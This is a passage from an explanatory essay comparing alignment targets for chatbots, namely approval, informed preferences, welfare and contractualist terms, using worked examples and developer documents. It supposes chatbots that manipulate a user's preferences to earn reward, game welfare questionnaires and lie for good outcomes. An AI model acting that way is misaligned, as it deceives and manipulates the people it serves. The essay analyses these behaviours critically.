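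Better models may not fix bias, though. Tomczak warns of a loop in which an AI system learns a society's judgments and then reinforces their faults when people consult it. Better models also leave the third complaint unanswered. If an AI spectator approves of one answer and informed annotators approve of another, the developer needs an independent reason to trust one of them. If that reason is how things turned out for the people involved, then welfare is the target and approval is a way to estimate it. The case for approval as the target is stronger on questions that outcomes don't settle, such as which flatmate behaved worse.

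### What stakeholders would want if they knew more

A developer who aims at informed preferences follows Harsanyi's rule of correcting people's factual beliefs but not their values. This rule suits a world where people want very different lives, and it protects the wheelchair user from an annotator who thinks his life must be miserable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as a partial solution. An AI system might estimate what someone would want with better information, or even after thinking harder about their own values.

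One problem with rewarding preference satisfaction is that preferences can change for reasons other than learning. People may stop wanting what they can't have, and an AI system rewarded for satisfying preferences can earn more by making them easier to satisfy. For example, suppose a woman wants to learn enough Spanish to talk to her mother-in-law. The lessons are hard, and on an average day the chatbot satisfies 0.4 of what she wants, for a total of 12 over 30 days. Alternatively, it could spend ten days nudging her towards easy vocabulary quizzes, satisfying only 0.3 a day while she resists. Once she wants only the quizzes, it satisfies 0.9 a day for the remaining twenty days. The total is then 3 + 18 = 21, so a system trained to maximise the total would change what she wants.

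A developer could score every day by the user's original wishes. If the quizzes are worth only 0.1 a day by that standard, nudging her earns 3 + 2 = 5, less than the lessons earn. But the developer would also keep judging her days by her old wishes if she later decided, for good reasons, that she would rather read Spanish novels. The developer would have to distinguish legitimate changes of mind from illegitimate ones, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to do so.

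Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a different remedy, which is to build a system with incomplete preferences. It would rank one grammar lesson above another and one quiz above another, but it would not rank a month of lessons against a month of quizzes. It would then have no incentive to steer the learner from one to the other. They concede that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale. Even if it worked, it would only remove the incentive. Her wishes could still shrink by accident or for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

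Asking people for their reasons may help. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes Edelman and colleagues' proposal that AI systems learn values together with a justification for them, because a bare preference may result from manipulation or addiction. Someone who returns to a chatbot every night because it explains things well has given a better reason for wanting it than someone who says they can't stop. But neither reasons nor facts settle conflicts between people. The man with the old sofa may know all about the gate and still want to leave the sofa on the pavement.

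### Welfare, measured as directly as possible

Economists have often used preference satisfaction as a stand-in for welfare, but a developer who can measure welfare itself seems not to need one. Immediate satisfaction was a poor guide to which of the two shopping chatbots described earlier served customers better. Developers could instead track whether people keep what they buy, how lonely they feel after a month, or whether they are still speaking to their flatmates. A welfare target can also include those who can't rate a chatbot's answers, such as toddlers and hens.

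One worry about rewarding welfare is paternalism. If the nurse who wants to spend her savings on travel would be better off with a pension, a chatbot trained to promote her welfare might keep bringing up the pension, or make the travel budget look worse than it is. Another worry is that somebody has to choose a theory of welfare. Suppose a widower has always wanted to stay in his village but is lonely there, and his daughter has offered him a flat near her. He knows he would feel happier if he moved, but he would still rather stay. Moving is better for him if welfare is happiness, while staying is better if welfare is getting what he wants. On an objective-list account, the answer depends on whether independence matters more than family.

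Supporters can answer the first worry by separating the goal from the method. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that philosophers have long distinguished a standard for judging results from a procedure for making decisions. A developer who cares only about welfare might still train a chatbot to inform people and leave the choice to them, because the chatbot knows little about their lives and because people who feel managed stop listening. This answer is convincing while chatbots are poor judges of what is good for someone, but it gets weaker as they improve. Anyone who would object to steering even when it makes people better off needs a limit on how the chatbot may pursue welfare.

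The choice of theory often matters less than the widower's case suggests. Weeks of silence between flatmates are unpleasant, neither of them would want the silence if they foresaw it, and it may end their friendship. The silence is therefore bad on all three accounts of welfare. A developer could reward changes that are improvements on every plausible account, and in cases like the widower's have the chatbot lay out the considerations without recommending anything.

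Goodhart's law applies to direct measures of welfare too. A chatbot trained to raise people's scores on a life-satisfaction questionnaire could do so by teaching them to expect less, or by discouraging unhappy users from filling it in. Welfare measures are safer as a check on a chatbot trained in some other way, at least if developers don't then adjust the training until the scores improve.

### Terms that everyone could accept

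Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer a target that doesn't require people to agree about what is good. People with different values can still agree on rules for an AI system in a particular role, much as drivers with different destinations agree on which side of the road to use. This approach is called contractualism, from the idea that moral rules are terms people could accept. For a general assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest starting from the ideal of a good human assistant, who doesn't presume to know what you want, admits that some options can't be ranked, puts your values ahead of a passing request, and won't harm other people on your behalf.

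Bringing everyone affected together for each decision would be impossible. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, therefore propose that an AI system should approximate the agreement people would reach, and spend more effort on the approximation when more is at stake. In a routine case it follows an established rule. In an unusual one it simulates a negotiation. They suggest that the system choose whichever method has the highest expected value of

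(gain to person 1 × gain to person 2 × … × gain to person n) − cost of the method

Suppose following a rule gives a product of 3, minus 0.1 for the effort, and simulating a negotiation gives 3.5, minus 1 for the effort. The rule is better, by 2.9 to 2.5. If the case is so unusual that the rule gives only 1 while a negotiation would give 6, the negotiation is better, by 5 to 0.9. Levine and colleagues give the example of a town that bans noise after 10 pm. If every neighbour has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, the ban no longer serves its purpose that night.

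The researchers tested the idea on 240 decisions that an AI agent might face. In half of them, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone, for instance by opening a protected file whose owner nobody could reach. Models told to follow rules did poorly on these cases. Models told to simulate a negotiation got nearly everything right but wrote the most text. Models told to choose between the two methods were usually accurate and wrote an intermediate amount. But the researchers had decided the correct answers to the hard cases by asking what a negotiation would produce, so the results show that models can carry out the method but give little evidence about whether its answers are right.

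A deeper problem is that there may be no single agreement to approximate. Suppose the two flatmates could choose any of three rotas, each of which would benefit them both.

| Rota | Her gain | His gain | Sum | Product | Share of her best gain | Share of his best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He washes up every day, and she pays for the broadband | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 100% | 25% |
| He does weekdays, she does weekends | 3 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 60% | 60% |
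| They alternate | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 40% | 100% |

Adding the gains selects the first rota. Multiplying them, as the mathematician John Nash proposed, selects the third. Another rule from bargaining theory, which gives both people the same share of their own largest possible gain, selects the second. Nash's rule and the equal-share rule have an advantage over adding because they don't require anyone to compare his gains with hers, so doubling all his numbers would change neither choice. Levine and colleagues use the product but accept that other definitions are possible, including one based on terms that nobody could reasonably reject.

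The result also depends on where the bargaining starts. If it starts from a clear pavement, the neighbours will refuse to let the man leave his sofa out, because they would lose 4 and 2. If it starts from what he would do without an agreement, the sofa is already on the pavement. Booking the collection then leaves him 2 worse off and the neighbours 6 better off between them, so he will agree only if they pay him. Most people would think this unfair, but the formula doesn't determine which starting point to use. Oddly, when gains are measured from a clear pavement, the collection leaves both neighbours exactly where they were, so the product is 1 × 0 × 0 = 0 and the formula ranks the collection no higher than doing nothing.

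Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond that the terms must be fair as well as mutually beneficial, and that people will find it easier to agree on rules than on a single scale for comparing everyone's lives. They add that disagreement is often harmless. If two people want different styles of recipe, each can have their own assistant. These are good points, but much depends on what "fair" means, and agreement matters most when a system affects other people. Even so, indeterminate terms can rule out many options. For example, none of the three bargaining rules would pick a rota that left both flatmates worse off.

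### The quarrel under each target

In the original example about the dishes, all four targets favour the critical answer over the affirming one. An informed spectator would see that the note was harsh and that an apology would help. If both flatmates foresaw the weeks of silence, neither would want the affirming answer. Their combined welfare is higher after the critical answer. The flatmate could reasonably reject a rule that let chatbots call absent people inconsiderate on one person's word. So could the user, since she may be the absent one next time.

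Small changes to the story separate the targets.

| Change to the story | Spectator's approval | Informed preferences | Welfare | Acceptable terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Critical answer | Critical answer | Critical answer | Critical answer |
| He had ignored five polite requests before the note | Perhaps the affirming answer | Critical answer | Critical answer | Critical answer, with more sympathy for her |
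| She foresees the silence but would rather lose the friendship than apologise | Probably the critical answer | She wants the affirming answer, he wants the critical one | Depends on the theory of welfare | Help her to complain without condemning him |
| A false claim that he is distraught would produce a warmer apology | Critical answer | Critical answer, if they mind deception | The false claim | Critical answer |

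In the second row, the spectator cares about who deserves an apology, but the effects of the two answers haven't changed. The third row shows that the informed-preference target is incomplete, because it specifies what each flatmate wants but not whose wish should prevail. If welfare means satisfying informed preferences, the affirming answer may now be better for her, though hedonists would still count the silence against it.

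The last row is the most troubling for a welfare target. If the lie is worth +2 to each flatmate and the honest answer +1, the target favors the lie, but most people would not accept a chatbot that lied to them whenever it expected good results. A supporter could object that the woman will trust the chatbot less once she finds out, though she may never find out.

### What developers say they are aiming at

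The October version of OpenAI's Model Spec rejects immediate approval as a target. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where its abilities are most needed, and a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. OpenAI's solution is for the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and to raise those points when appropriate. The model should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

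The Spec's example is someone who might regret sending an angry email, which is similar to the note on the flatmate's door. A chatbot following this guidance would warn the woman that her firm message could end in silence, then let her decide. OpenAI therefore aims for something like informed preferences, but leaves people free to act on the preferences they actually have.

Other parts of the Spec point to other targets. Minimising harm includes accounting for an action's foreseeable consequences, so the welfare of people who aren't users also counts. OpenAI has kept the firmer safety boundaries, but it has moved the principle on controlling side effects down to a level where users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this move, though it may change little in practice because users could already authorise such effects.

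The Spec also treats style differently from Coyne, who would let designers decide it because the product is theirs. OpenAI has retired most of its detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to what people prefer. It still tells the model not to slant answers to please users, which is a form of sycophancy. According to Newsroom America, users may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they would like to hear.

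Anthropic also trains its models on a written document, which it calls a constitution. In the original method, as Levine and colleagues describe it, the model uses the constitution to criticise and revise its own answers, and learns from the revisions. It then generates more answers, and evaluations of these against the constitution provide the data for a reward model. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. That emphasis seems closer to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' ideal of a good assistant than to the other targets discussed here. It presumably leaves more to the model's judgment than rules do, including when to tell users that what they want now conflicts with their long-term interests.

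In Coyne's terms, both companies rely heavily on extension, because their own staff choose the principles. A model that applies a principle such as "avoid harm" also draws on what it learned from human writing about harm. This is a kind of evidence, but it is hard to tell whose views it reflects. In a variation called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative outside group chooses the principles, which gives those principles some claim to authority.

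OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Part of the difficulty is that developers still have to turn a principle about helping people reflect into a reward. An AI judge can check whether the chatbot mentioned the risk of weeks of silence, but the conversation ends before the woman decides what to send, so the judge cannot take her decision into account.
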